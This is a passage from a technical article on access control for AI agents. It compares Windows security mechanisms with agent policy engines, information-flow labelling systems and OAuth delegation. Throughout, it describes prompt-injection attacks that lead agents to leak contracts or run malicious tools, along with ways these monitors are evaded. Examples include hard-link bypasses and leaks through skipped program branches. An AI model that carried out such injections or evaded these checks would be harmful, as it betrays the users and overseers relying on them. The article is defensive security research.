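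In April, Microsoft (2026) released its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, which evaluates each tool call against rules in Cedar or other formats. It also scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the model reads them and inspects what the tools return. Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) measured a median delay of 0.069 milliseconds for the full set of checks on a Windows 11 computer, and 0.416 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. Writing the audit record took about two thirds of the median time. The test ran inside one process with no network traffic, so these figures aren't comparable with those for Aegis, which include a request to the gateway.

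Microsoft also ran 60 prompts, 45 of them hostile, against agents that had safety rules only in their instructions, and found a violation rate of 26.67%. maxrave.dev's *Agent Governance Toolkit treats AI agent safety like infrastructure* reports that the project's own documentation gives a rate of 0% when the toolkit enforces the rules. A deterministic engine should score 0% on calls that its rules clearly forbid, but a small internal test can't show how many harmful calls the rules fail to cover. Microsoft's summary doesn't name the model or report how many legitimate tasks the agents completed.

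Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* classifies the toolkit as application-layer middleware, not kernel isolation, although the launch announcement described its policy engine as "the kernel for AI agents". The SRM works even if an application's developer doesn't know about it, whereas Aegis and the toolkit work only on calls that pass through them. If a developer gives the agent another route to the same service, Aegis and the toolkit fail Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor check every reference.

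When nobody has written any rules, AgentCore refuses every call, as Windows does when a resource has an empty DACL, but the toolkit allows every call, as Windows does when the DACL is missing. Microsoft warns that a developer could install the toolkit, forget to load the policy files and see a dashboard that describes the agent as "governed" while the toolkit enforces nothing. For live systems, Microsoft recommends the toolkit's strict mode, which refuses whatever the rules don't allow.

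In June 2026 Microsoft added the Agent Control Specification, a common format for describing where an agent's checks take place. Microsoft defines eight such places, including before and after each model call and tool call. A check can allow an action, allow it with a warning, refuse it or escalate it. For each decision, the policy engine can consider only the context that the program running the agent supplies, such as the user's role, the sensitivity of the data and earlier calls.

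### When the argument is a program

A refund tool does one thing, and its arguments describe that thing fairly completely. Coding agents usually also have a tool that runs commands in a shell. Tom's agent might propose this call:

```
tool:       run_command
arguments:  command = "python fix_links.py"
```

The call's only argument is a line of text that could trigger thousands of operations or none. The script might repair the links on Tom's website, delete his photographs, or download another program and run it. A policy engine can read the script first, but no general method can determine what every program will do. The script may also load other files, and an attacker may be able to change the script between the check and the run.

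A rule can check a tool call by matching the command's text, but such rules tend to be too strict or too loose. In tests of AgentSpec, a system with hand-written rules for tool calls, one rule refused anything that ran Python. It stopped many attacks hidden in scripts, but it also kept the agent from testing its own code. Together, the rules made about a quarter of harmless calls fail.

A dishonest author can hide an operation even in a tool with a narrow purpose. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives the example of a tool that correctly checks whether a code patch is well formed, but also deletes a Linux system file that holds password information for user groups. The call contains only the tool's name and the location of the patch, so a policy engine has no evidence of the deletion.

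NT avoids this problem because the SRM doesn't check access until the program asks to open a particular resource. However, the SRM can't refuse an operation merely because the task doesn't need it.

### Checking each operation as it happens

AgentBouncer checks individual operations and also uses some knowledge of the task. It runs on Linux and checks system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel for actions such as opening a file or starting another program. The kernel pauses each relevant call and passes it to AgentBouncer, which allows or refuses it before it takes effect. Joos and Pradel explicitly base the design on Anderson's reference monitor.

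A typical coding task led to about 28,000 of these decisions. Sixty fixed rules settled 97% of them, for example by allowing programs to read the system's shared libraries. AgentBouncer reused earlier decisions for nearly all the rest and consulted a language model 7.8 times per task on average. Joos and Pradel estimate that without these shortcuts, the model would have needed more than 25 hours and cost about $13 per task.

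The model receives the task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call and the operation. It assesses whether the operation is necessary and safe. It should refuse an unsafe operation even if the task requires it. The less necessary an operation seems, the more confident the model must be that it is safe. For instance, it should let an agent add a line to the user's shell start-up file if the task is to change the shell's settings, but not if the task is to update a README file.

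A refused operation fails with a permission error, and the rest of the program can continue. In the patch example, AgentBouncer refused the deletion, but the tool still checked the patch and the agent finished its task. For network requests, a system call shows only a numeric address and usually encrypted data, so AgentBouncer sends web traffic through a proxy that decrypts it and shows the judge the full address and content.

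Joos and Pradel tested a coding agent, mini-swe-agent, on real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna served as both the agent's model and the judge. They combined 85 attack goals with four ways of reaching the agent: an instruction in the task description, a malicious tool, a planted script and a poisoned code repository. This made 340 attacks. They also ran five other defences, four of which appear here:

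| Defence | What it examines | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Harmless tool calls that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.41% | 71.47% | Not applicable |
| AgentSpec | Tool calls, by fixed rules | 28.82% | 63.53% | 25.87% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Tool calls, by a safety classifier | 11.47% | 1.18% | 71.57% |
| Drift | Tool calls, against a plan | 83.53% | 67.06% | 1.04% |
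| AgentSentinel | System events, after they occur | 33.82% | 76.47% | 2.48% |
| AgentBouncer | System calls, before they take effect | 10.59% | 72.94% | 0.25% |

Differences of a few points in completed tasks may be due to chance, but the other differences are large. Drift rarely interfered with legitimate work, but it stopped none of the attacks that used malicious tools, planted scripts or poisoned repositories, because the tool calls looked normal. Llama Guard stopped most attacks only by refusing most of the agent's work. AgentSentinel detected the deletion in the patch example and killed the process responsible, but the file was already gone.

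AgentBouncer increased the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds and the cost of using models by 38%. That delay may be acceptable for a coding agent working in the background, but it would annoy someone waiting for each answer.

### The price of a judge that can be wrong

To see how much the model judge contributed, Joos and Pradel removed it and refused every tool call that the fixed rules didn't allow. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.24% of its tasks because it could no longer save changes to the code. The judge makes the system useful, but attackers can try to manipulate it. With the judge in place, attacks succeeded in 14.12% of cases when attackers could put text in the task description, which the judge reads, and in 7.06% when they couldn't.

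Some of the judge's mistakes came from missing information. Its input showed that a program was trying to write to the shell start-up file, but not what the program would write, and 5 of the 20 attacks of this type succeeded. Reusing decisions caused two more failures. In one, the judge allowed a harmless command to read a file about the processor and extended the permission to the whole system folder containing it. A malicious tool later used that permission to read a different setting.

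When another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was both agent and judge, 7.65% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 87.06% of its tasks. Both results are better, but they show that changing a model can change what the system permits even if nobody edits a rule. Nobody can analyse a language model as completely as Anderson required, either. Joos and Pradel offer no formal guarantee and recommend combining AgentBouncer with least-privilege access control. If Tom's agent also ran in a container that could not reach his photographs, a wrong answer from the judge could not expose them.

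### Calls that are harmful only together

Most attacks that got past AgentBouncer consisted of steps that aren't clearly harmful on their own, such as reading a configuration file. Rules about single tool calls have the same compositional risk that Errico described. In its list of the toolkit's limitations, Microsoft gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a database and send Slack messages. The toolkit will let the agent read the customer list and then post it to a public channel.

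The refund agent can do harm with a single tool by repeating a permitted call. If it issues ten refunds of $450 for the same broken chair, each one is under the limit and goes to the original card, but the company has paid out $4,500. Lowering the limit to $50 would block the legitimate refund, and the agent could still pay out as much by repeating the call more often. The refund service could cap total refunds at the price of the order, but there is no equivalent cap for a leaked customer list.

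A rule based only on the current call can't distinguish the tenth refund from the first. Some engines can now also check earlier calls. For example, AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* shows how to cap the total that an agent transfers within five minutes. But the cap applies only within one session, and AWS warns that a caller who chooses the session ID can reset such a limit by starting a new session.

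## How can a decision take account of what the agent has already read and done?

Enforcing a cap on transfers requires only the total so far, but protecting Maria's mailbox requires a record of what her agent has read. The agent may read the contract and may send email, but once it has read the contract, it should not email a stranger. Once it has read a stranger's message, its next step may no longer reflect what Maria wants. Authorisation that depends on earlier events is called history-dependent.

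### Why a Windows integrity level is not enough

The nearest equivalent in Windows is the integrity level in the access token, which keeps less trusted processes from changing more trusted files. Windows normally sets the level when a process starts, and it doesn't lower the level when the process reads untrusted data. If Maria's agent runs at medium integrity and the fourth message it opens is the attacker's email, its level stays medium, so no rule based on integrity levels alone can treat the agent as untrusted only after that message.

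A launcher could start the agent at low integrity instead. The agent would then be as restricted when handling a genuine supplier's message as when handling the attacker's, and it could not save a reply in an ordinary drafts folder. A program can lower its own integrity level while running, but somebody has to write the code that decides when, and any handles the program has already opened keep their access rights.

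Windows also doesn't track where copied data came from. If a medium-integrity process copies text from a low-integrity file into a new file, Windows treats the new file as medium. The attacker's text can therefore end up in a file with the same integrity level as Maria's own. To prevent this, each piece of data needs a label that stays with it when it is copied.

### How labels combine

A provenance label records where a piece of data came from and how far the system may trust or share it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, presented FIDES, a Microsoft research system that attaches such labels to everything an agent handles. Each label has an integrity part, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality part, which is the set of people who may read the data. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted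 if either piece is, and only people who may read both may read the result:

(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂), where i₁ ⊔ i₂ is "trusted" only if both are trusted.

A language model can mix anything in its context, which is all the text it has received for the task. In its simplest form, the method therefore gives each tool call the combined label of the whole context. If an email's permitted readers are its sender and recipients, the attack on Maria's mailbox looks like this:

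| The agent reads | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's request | Trusted; anyone | Trusted; anyone |
| The attacker's message | Untrusted; Maria and the attacker | Untrusted; Maria and the attacker |
| The customer's contract | Untrusted; Maria and the customer | Untrusted; Maria |

The model now proposes to email the contract to the attacker. This call breaks two basic rules that Costa and colleagues describe. First, a consequential action, such as sending email, must come from a trusted context, and this context is untrusted. Second, data may go only to its permitted readers, and the attacker is no longer one of them.

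The same rules prevent Maria's agent from doing its job. The first supplier's message makes the context untrusted, so the system blocks every reply after that. It also blocks the agent from forwarding the contract to her lawyer, even though she asked it to.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

FIDES and CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind presented in 2025, avoid this problem by using two models. The planner chooses the tool calls without seeing untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces this arrangement to Willison's Dual LLM pattern of 2023.

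When a tool returns data that would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The request about the lawyer then takes two calls:

```
read_email("customer contract")               result: #contract
send_email(to = "lawyer", body = #contract)
```

The planner takes both the lawyer's address and the decision to send from Maria's request, so the call is trusted even though the body is not. The lawyer is still not one of the contract's permitted readers, but a policy can waive that restriction for trusted calls, on the assumption that Maria meant to share the document.

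The planner has to learn something from the suppliers' messages to answer them. It can ask the quarantined model whether the sender is waiting for a payment date and restrict the answer to true or false. An attacker may be able to force the wrong answer, but can hardly fit an instruction to steal a contract into a single bit. A FIDES policy can therefore let the planner send email after seeing such answers.

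CaMeL's planner writes the whole plan before the agent reads any messages. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, which a special interpreter executes. For Maria's suppliers, it might look like this:

```
for mail in unread_mail():
    waiting = ask_quarantined("Is the sender waiting
                  for a payment date?", mail, bool)
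    if waiting:
        date = payment_date(mail.sender)
        send_email(to = mail.sender, body = date)
```

The attacker's message can make `waiting` true, but it can't add a line that searches for the contract.

A fixed plan does not protect the data that passes through it. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, an agent follows a plan to read the messages in a chat channel, have the quarantined model extract Bob's email address from them, and send a meeting time to that address. Anyone who can post in the channel can supply a false address. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and values derived from it inherit the label. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' labels against a policy. In this example, the policy could block sending to any address that came from the channel.

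CaMeL's planner has to anticipate every step. The plan above has no branch for a supplier who asks Maria's agent to send the date to a colleague instead. CaMeL's restricted Python also lacks user-defined and recursive functions, according to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026). That paper's system, TACIT, lets agents write ordinary Scala and has the compiler check that code handling classified data can't print it, save it or send it anywhere.

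When the plan is written in advance, a system can check all of it before any tool runs. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT converts a CaMeL plan into a finite-state model and tests it against rules about the order of events. One rule might require approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. Another might require the agent to close every ticket it opens, which a monitor can't ensure just by refusing calls. If the plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT gives the planner a sequence of steps that would break it and prompts it to repair the plan.

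### What the guarantees cover

Costa and colleagues proved that their label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, meaning that the agent never copies secret data directly to a place the attacker can see. The proof doesn't cover what the attacker can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent emails an outsider only when the contract is worth over a million dollars, even a blank email reveals something about its value. They also considered a stronger property, non-interference, under which secrets don't affect anything the attacker observes. They judged it too restrictive for secrecy because it would rule out almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. Their proof also assumes that the model is deterministic and the labels are correct, and it ignores clues such as timing.

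CaMeL has no comparable proof. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that it can leak secrets through steps that a program skips. Their example, in outline, is a plan that reveals whether a bank balance is above a threshold:

```
rich = True
tmp  = True
if balance > threshold:  tmp = False
if tmp:                  rich = False
if rich:                 send_email(attacker, "rich!")
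```

CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when the program executes an assignment to it under a secret condition. If the balance is high, `tmp` becomes false and secret, so the program skips the fourth line. That leaves `rich` true and still marked public, so the email goes out. If the balance is low, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out. The attacker learns whether the balance is high or low, and CaMeL doesn't detect the leak.

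Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and proved a form of non-interference for every program in it, including programs that a model writes during the run. They wrote the proof in Lean, which checks each step of a proof, and also verified the interpreter that calls the model. The theorem doesn't cover information leaked by whether a program finishes. A program can also override an integrity label with an explicit "endorse" instruction, but an auditor can find these overrides by searching for that instruction.

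CaMeL protects the plan only within a single agent. If one agent pastes text from a database into its instructions to another, the second agent's planner treats the text as a trusted request. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that used this weakness to make a notification agent email job applicants' details to an outsider, although CaMeL protected every agent involved.

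### How many tasks the rules prevent

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, with GPT-4o as both planner and quarantined model. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking, averaged over five runs:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
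| FIDES, no rules | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with label rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With the rules on, the ordinary agent could complete only a fifth of the Slack tasks. FIDES recovered some of the losses but still completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. Many of its banking failures were by design, because the tasks required following instructions in a file, such as paying a bill, and FIDES blocks payments that depend on untrusted text. The tests did not use true-or-false answers, which might have allowed it to complete some of the other tasks.

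In the tests with attacks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and none with the rules on. However, Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company has no such list of attacks, and the rules would not stop an attack through a field that the company wrongly trusts.

Better models lose fewer tasks under FIDES and CaMeL. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with five models on 112 industrial tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark, in which one agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points overall, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

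These newer figures understate how much full protection reduces performance, because Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's policies on data and tested only the fixed plan. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Garby and colleagues found that turning the policies on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed. Their LLMbda agent, which always enforces its rules, did about as well as CaMeL without policies, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs.

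### Rules about earlier calls

Labels alone don't limit how often an agent acts or determine who should receive a message. Even if anyone may read a summary, an agent can still send it to the wrong person, or send it to the right person ten times. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for such cases, with a monitor that records the task so far.

In the main example, an agent has to send Alice the public parts of a private report. The policy requires the message body to come from Sanitize, company code that copies only approved fields. Alice's address has to match the result of one particular directory lookup, and the agent gets one attempt to send. The agent passes earlier results by reference instead of supplying the text, so it can't pass off the raw report as Sanitize's output. Another type of rule can require a review step between reading and sending.

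The monitor deducts the attempt before the mail tool runs, so a failed send also counts. This prevents an agent from sending twice when the first attempt only appeared to fail, but the agent needs new permission after a real failure. Similarly, a quota of one refund per order would stop the refund agent from refunding the same broken chair more than once within a task.

Broadening a limited-use permission can block a legitimate job and allow a new kind of mistake. Suppose a policy lists two single-use permissions, the first to delete file B and the second to delete file A, and the agent's job is to delete A and then B. An administrator widens the first permission to cover either file. Agenra uses the first permission that fits, so deleting A now uses up the widened one, and the agent can no longer delete B. It could, however, delete A twice.

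Agenra can check whether a revised policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old one did. Shivakumar and colleagues tested this on 51 revisions they wrote themselves. The checks approved all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. A revision that passes can still be unsafe because it may also allow new sequences, as when somebody raises Alice's quota to two.

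The Lean proofs cover these approvals and several properties of the monitor. It enforces the quotas and the rules about where an argument came from, and it accepts Alice's address only from the chosen lookup. For tools that pass on sensitivity labels unchanged, confidential data can reach a public message only through a declared release such as Sanitize. The proofs assume that:

- the monitor handles one call at a time;
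- the company has labelled its data correctly and declared everything each tool reads;
- the tools do what their declarations promise, so that Sanitize really removes the secrets;
- the unverified Python code that translates policies and runs the tools is correct.

A proof also can't supply a rule that somebody forgot. The policy in the main example doesn't say what Sanitize must work on, so the agent could run it on an attacker's text and send the result to Alice. Shivakumar and colleagues show that one more rule would prevent this.

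In trials with an earlier version of the policy, attackers got an unguarded Qwen model to send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs, and a Hermes model in one of 20. Agenra reduced both to zero, as did a simple guard that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote by hand. But under attack, Qwen finished only five of the 20 tasks and Hermes ten, with or without a guard, so blocking the harmful call did not get the agents back to their work. In separate trials with newer Claude models, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so those trials show no benefit from Agenra.

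### Tracking data through a shell command

Agenra depends on developers to declare what each tool does, which they can't do for a tool that runs arbitrary commands. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) observes the command's effects instead. The system, which comes mainly from Google DeepMind and works on Linux, runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system. It records the system calls and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy. It then uses this record to infer a list of simpler actions, such as reading, copying or uploading a file, and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows everything, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

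Tether keeps a label for every file and one for the agent's context:

| Action | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|
| Read a file | The context's label combines with the file's |
| Write to a file | The file's label combines with the context's |
| Copy a file | The copy takes the original's label, combined with any label on the destination folder |
| Upload a file | None, but the policy can refuse on the basis of either label |

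In Sistla and colleagues' example, an agent uploads a status report to GitHub, overwrites the report with a copy of a sensitive list of servers, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, whereas an SRM access check would treat both the same.

Copying a file doesn't change the context's label, because the model hasn't seen the contents. This lets an agent move sensitive files without losing permission to do other work.

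Tom could use similar labels to keep the passwords in server.conf off his website. He would need a rule against copying sensitive files into the website folder, and another to stop the agent from writing there after it has read a sensitive file.

Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean that a refused action never changes the labels and that the order of the rules makes no difference. For the policy in their experiments, they also proved seven safety properties that hold for any sequence of permitted actions. For example, data labelled "secret" never enters the agent's context if none was there at the start, and the agent can't gain administrator rights after reading sensitive or untrusted data.

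These proofs are about the simplified actions. They assume that Tether has inferred the right actions from the system calls, which Sistla and colleagues could test but not prove. When they had an AI model try to get past an early version, the model succeeded in 40% of attempts, partly because Tether did not track hard links, which give one file a second name. No proof about the simplified actions could have revealed this omission. After three rounds of fixes, the success rate was zero.

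The main experiment replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. The comparison was with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a model reviews commands, here Claude Sonnet 5:

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy in its instructions | 89.2% | 3.5% |

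The perfect score covers only runs that Tether can fully track, which excludes those with background processes or database queries. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy by testing it on runs from the benchmarks, so new attacks might succeed more often. They estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other are beyond any formal monitor, because recognising the harm requires understanding the content. For example, an agent that adds a flaw to a program it is supposed to edit breaks no rule about data flow.

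### When almost everything becomes untrusted

Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 17 came from commands that read secret or sensitive files incidentally. An agent that searches the whole disk for a word opens every file, including the secret ones. Tether has to treat the agent as having learned their contents, and it blocks later actions even if the search found nothing.

Label creep means that an agent can do less the longer it works, because combined data keeps the restrictions of every label and the basic rule never relaxes them. In Maria's mailbox, messages from just two suppliers leave her as the only permitted reader of anything based on both.

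*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to test whether dividing work among several agents slows the spread of sensitive labels. Most experiments used tasks with 20 tool calls, some of which introduced sensitive data, and labels never became less restrictive. Using more agents, connecting them directly and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them each slowed the spread. But the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents, and no arrangement reliably stopped the spread. The simulation counted tool calls that ran with a sensitive label, not failed tasks, and involved no language models.

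Another approach is to track influence more precisely. Most of the spread of labels may be unnecessary, because a model often ignores much of what it has read. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compared FIDES with a new tracker called NeuroTaint on 140 cases where the labelled data did not influence the outcome. FIDES raised a false alarm in 94 of them and NeuroTaint in one. However, NeuroTaint was wrong in all 14 cases where several sources covered overlapping topics.

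*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affected a tool call and removes the labels of the rest. With a small Qwen model on AgentDojo, it removed half of the unnecessary labels but missed a real influence in 3.9% of episodes. No attack succeeded in that test, but an attacker who finds the kind of influence that Sightline misses could get a necessary label removed, a weakness that FIDES's cruder rule doesn't have.

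A system can also confine the spread to a temporary copy of the agent. In *APPA* (2026), an agent creates a branch that reads the untrusted material, and only the branch's label becomes stricter. The branch returns its result in a fixed format and then disappears, while the original agent keeps its permissions. Agents with this protection completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a helper agent of this kind keep using tools after it has read untrusted text, as long as each call satisfies the label rules, so it can do longer jobs than a quarantined model without tools.

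Most long tasks need somebody to relax a label at some point. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that agents sometimes have good reason to follow instructions in outside documentation or to release part of a secret. Agenra's Sanitize, FIDES's true-or-false answers and LLMbda's "endorse" instruction are all ways to relax a label, and each depends on a person judging that the data is safe to use. If Maria wants her agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the bill will be labelled "untrusted" whether it is genuine or forged, so she or her company has to decide what else would make it acceptable.

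## How is authority passed from a person to an agent, and from agent to agent?

When Maria decides that a bill is genuine and tells her agent to pay it, the payment service must still verify that the request comes from her and determine how much of her authority the agent may use. The agent may also pass the job to another agent that specialises in payments. Windows NT had a method for the simplest case, in which a program acts for a user on the same computer.

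### Impersonation in Windows

Suppose Maria's company runs a document service on Windows. The service finds files for every employee, so its account can read all the files, including the salary file, which Maria isn't allowed to read. If Maria requests that file and the service opens it under its own account, the SRM allows the access because that account has permission.

The service can prevent this by impersonating Maria. Every process has a primary token, which records the authority it normally runs under. A thread can also carry an impersonation token, which represents a client. While it does, the SRM checks the thread's requests against the client's token instead of the process's. Microsoft's *Using Impersonation with Transport Security* describes this as common practice for services. The steps are:

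```
receive Maria's request for a file
impersonate Maria; if that fails, stop
open the file                    (SRM checks Maria's token)
stop impersonating
read the file and send it to Maria
```

Maria's request for the salary file now fails when the service tries to open it.

If the programmer forgets to impersonate, the service passes every test with ordinary files but also gives the salary file to anyone who asks. This makes it a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. Ignoring a failed attempt to impersonate has the same effect, because the thread keeps using the process's token. If the programmer forgets to stop impersonating, the thread may handle the next employee's request with Maria's rights.

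Agents also create a problem when they start processes, because a new process normally gets the service's primary token even if the thread that started it was impersonating a user. An agent service could therefore impersonate Maria correctly when it reads a file itself but run every shell command with its own much wider authority.

The client's program can limit how far a service may go by choosing one of four levels, which Microsoft's *Impersonation Levels (Authorization)* defines:

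| Level | What the service can do with Maria's identity |
|---|---|
| Anonymous | Neither learn it nor use it |
| Identification | Learn who she is and which privileges she has, but not act as her |
| Impersonation | Act as her on the same computer |
| Delegation | Act as her on other computers as well |

Microsoft says that only the identification and impersonation levels worked before Windows 2000. The client program's code sets the level, so Maria can't choose it. O'Reilly's *What Is the COM(+) Impersonation Level?* explains that the level exists only to protect the client. Without it, a hostile service that got an administrator's program to connect could act as the administrator.

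The levels control where a service can act as Maria, but not what it can do there. At the impersonation level, if she asks a service for one file, it can open every file she can open.

### As the user or as itself

An agent can work under its user's identity or its own. If it uses the user's, nobody has to set up permissions for it, and it can't open anything the user can't. But, as with an uncontained agent on Windows, nobody can tell its actions from the user's or restrict it without restricting the user.

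Giving the agent its own identity, like the local agent accounts in Windows, solves this, but somebody then has to grant the agent access to everything it needs. The agent can also end up with more access than the people who use it. For example, if the whole office shares an invoice agent that can read every contract, a new employee who isn't allowed to see the contracts can ask the agent what they say.

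The intersection rule avoids both problems by requiring two permissions for every action. If *U* is the set of actions the user may take and *G* is the set granted to the agent, the agent may take only the actions in *U* ∩ *G*. The new employee can't get the contracts through the agent, because getting them is not in *U*. The agent can't approve payments for Maria unless somebody has granted it that right, even though she can approve them herself.

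A restricted token applies the same rule on one computer, because the SRM grants a request only if both the user's SIDs and the restricting SIDs allow it. Impersonation does not apply this rule, because the SRM checks only Maria's rights, *U*, while the document service impersonates her, and only the service's own rights, *S*, after the service stops. Over time the service can do anything in *U* ∪ *S*, so its programmers have to choose the right authority for each step.

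Some useful agents can't work under the intersection rule. A company might want an agent to tell any employee the average salary in a department without revealing individual salaries. The agent has to read records that its user isn't allowed to see, so it needs authority of its own. The company would then have to limit what the agent can return, for example by giving it a tool that can only calculate averages for groups of at least ten people.

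### From one computer to many

Maria's agent does most of its work on other companies' computers, which the SRM on her PC cannot control. Windows first dealt with a similar problem inside company networks. At the delegation level, a service that administrators trust to act for users can receive Maria's network credentials. According to O'Reilly, these normally travel in a ticket of the Kerberos authentication system. In Windows 2000, the trusted service could then act as Maria towards any other service on the network. Windows Server 2003 let administrators list the services that the trusted service could contact.

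Web services mostly use OAuth, which lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. An OAuth token usually has an expiry time, an audience (the service it is for) and a scope, which is a list of permitted kinds of action, such as reading invoices. An authorisation server issues the token and normally signs it so the receiving service can detect changes.

An agent shouldn't forward the OAuth token it receives from Maria to every service it calls, because each of those services could reuse it. OAuth token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardised in 2020 as RFC 8693, is safer. The agent sends the authorisation server Maria's token and, optionally, a second token that proves its own identity. It also states which service it wants to call and what it wants to do there. If the server approves the request, it issues a new token for that purpose.

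The standard allows two kinds of result. In what it calls impersonation, the new OAuth token identifies only Maria, so the service can't tell that an agent is involved. In delegation, it identifies Maria as the subject and records the agent in a separate field named `act`, for "actor". If one agent has called another, the `act` fields are nested:

```
sub:    maria
aud:    payment-service
scope:  invoices.read  payments.prepare
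exp:    17:00
act:    sub: payments-agent
        act:  sub: office-assistant
```

The outermost actor, in this case the payments agent, makes the request. The office assistant called the payments agent earlier. Maria's OAuth token may also have a `may_act` field that specifies who is allowed to act for her.

Each service has to check the OAuth tokens it receives, because no kernel enforces any of this. Microsoft lists the issuer, audience, expiry time and permissions among the things to check. A service that skips the audience check would accept an OAuth token that Maria's agent obtained for a different service. The developers of every web service have to get these checks right, whereas Microsoft had to get the access check right only once for a single Windows machine.

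### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft's identity service, Entra, has its own set of records for agents, called Agent ID:

| Record | What it is for | Can it sign in by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity blueprint | Defines a kind of agent and obtains OAuth tokens for the agents created from it | Yes |
| Agent identity | Represents one agent, with its own permissions | No |
| Agent's user account | Lets an agent use services that require a user | No |

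If Maria's company creates 20 invoice agents from one blueprint, each has its own identity, but all depend on the blueprint's credentials. An agent's user account is optional and, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026), belongs to exactly one agent identity.

Keeping credentials out of the individual agents leaves attackers fewer places to steal them from and the company only one set to replace. But anyone who steals the blueprint's credentials could probably obtain OAuth tokens for all 20 agents. A grant can also apply more widely than intended because, according to Microsoft, OAuth permissions granted to the blueprint pass to its agents. Microsoft recommends that services record an agent's blueprint for auditing but not use it to decide access, since a rule that admits the blueprint would admit every agent created from it.

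An agent can use these records in three ways. When it works for Maria, she signs in and the agent receives an OAuth token intended for its blueprint. The agent validates this token and exchanges it for tokens to the services it needs, using what Microsoft calls the On-Behalf-Of flow. Maria or an administrator must have consented to the agent's permissions, unless the agent inherited them from the blueprint.

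An autonomous agent works under its own identity, with permissions that an administrator has to approve. A nightly job that compares invoices with bank statements might run this way, because nobody is signed in. Without a user, the calculation has no *U*, so the agent can do everything in *G*. If an agent works for particular employees but the company makes it autonomous for convenience, the company loses the protection of the intersection rule.

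An agent with a user account looks like a human employee to the services it uses. Microsoft limits such an agent to the permissions delegated to its agent identity, even when it acts through the account. However, Microsoft notes that activity logs record requests from these accounts as a user's, so administrators have to match them with Entra's sign-in logs to find out which ones came from agents.

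Microsoft (2026) announced in November that Agent ID would also give Entra identities to agents built on other companies' platforms, including those of Google, Salesforce, Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and expected to finish adding these platforms in December. Each agent identity still works only within one customer's organisation, or tenant, so it doesn't by itself let Maria's agent deal with an agent at her supplier.

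### One request through two agents

Suppose Maria asks her office assistant to prepare this month's supplier payments for her to approve. The assistant delegates the job to a payments agent, which calls the payment service. The company has granted these rights:

| | Read invoices | Prepare payments | Approve payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Office assistant | Yes | Yes | No |
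| Payments agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With OAuth token exchange and delegation, the request could go as follows:

1. Maria signs in. The assistant receives an OAuth token that identifies her and is valid only at the assistant.
2. The assistant exchanges it for one that is valid only at the payments agent. This identifies Maria as the user and the assistant as the actor. Its scope covers reading invoices and preparing payments, the rights that Maria and the assistant share.
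3. The payments agent exchanges that for an OAuth token to the payment service. Maria is still the user, the payments agent is now the current actor, and the assistant is the earlier one. The scope stays the same.
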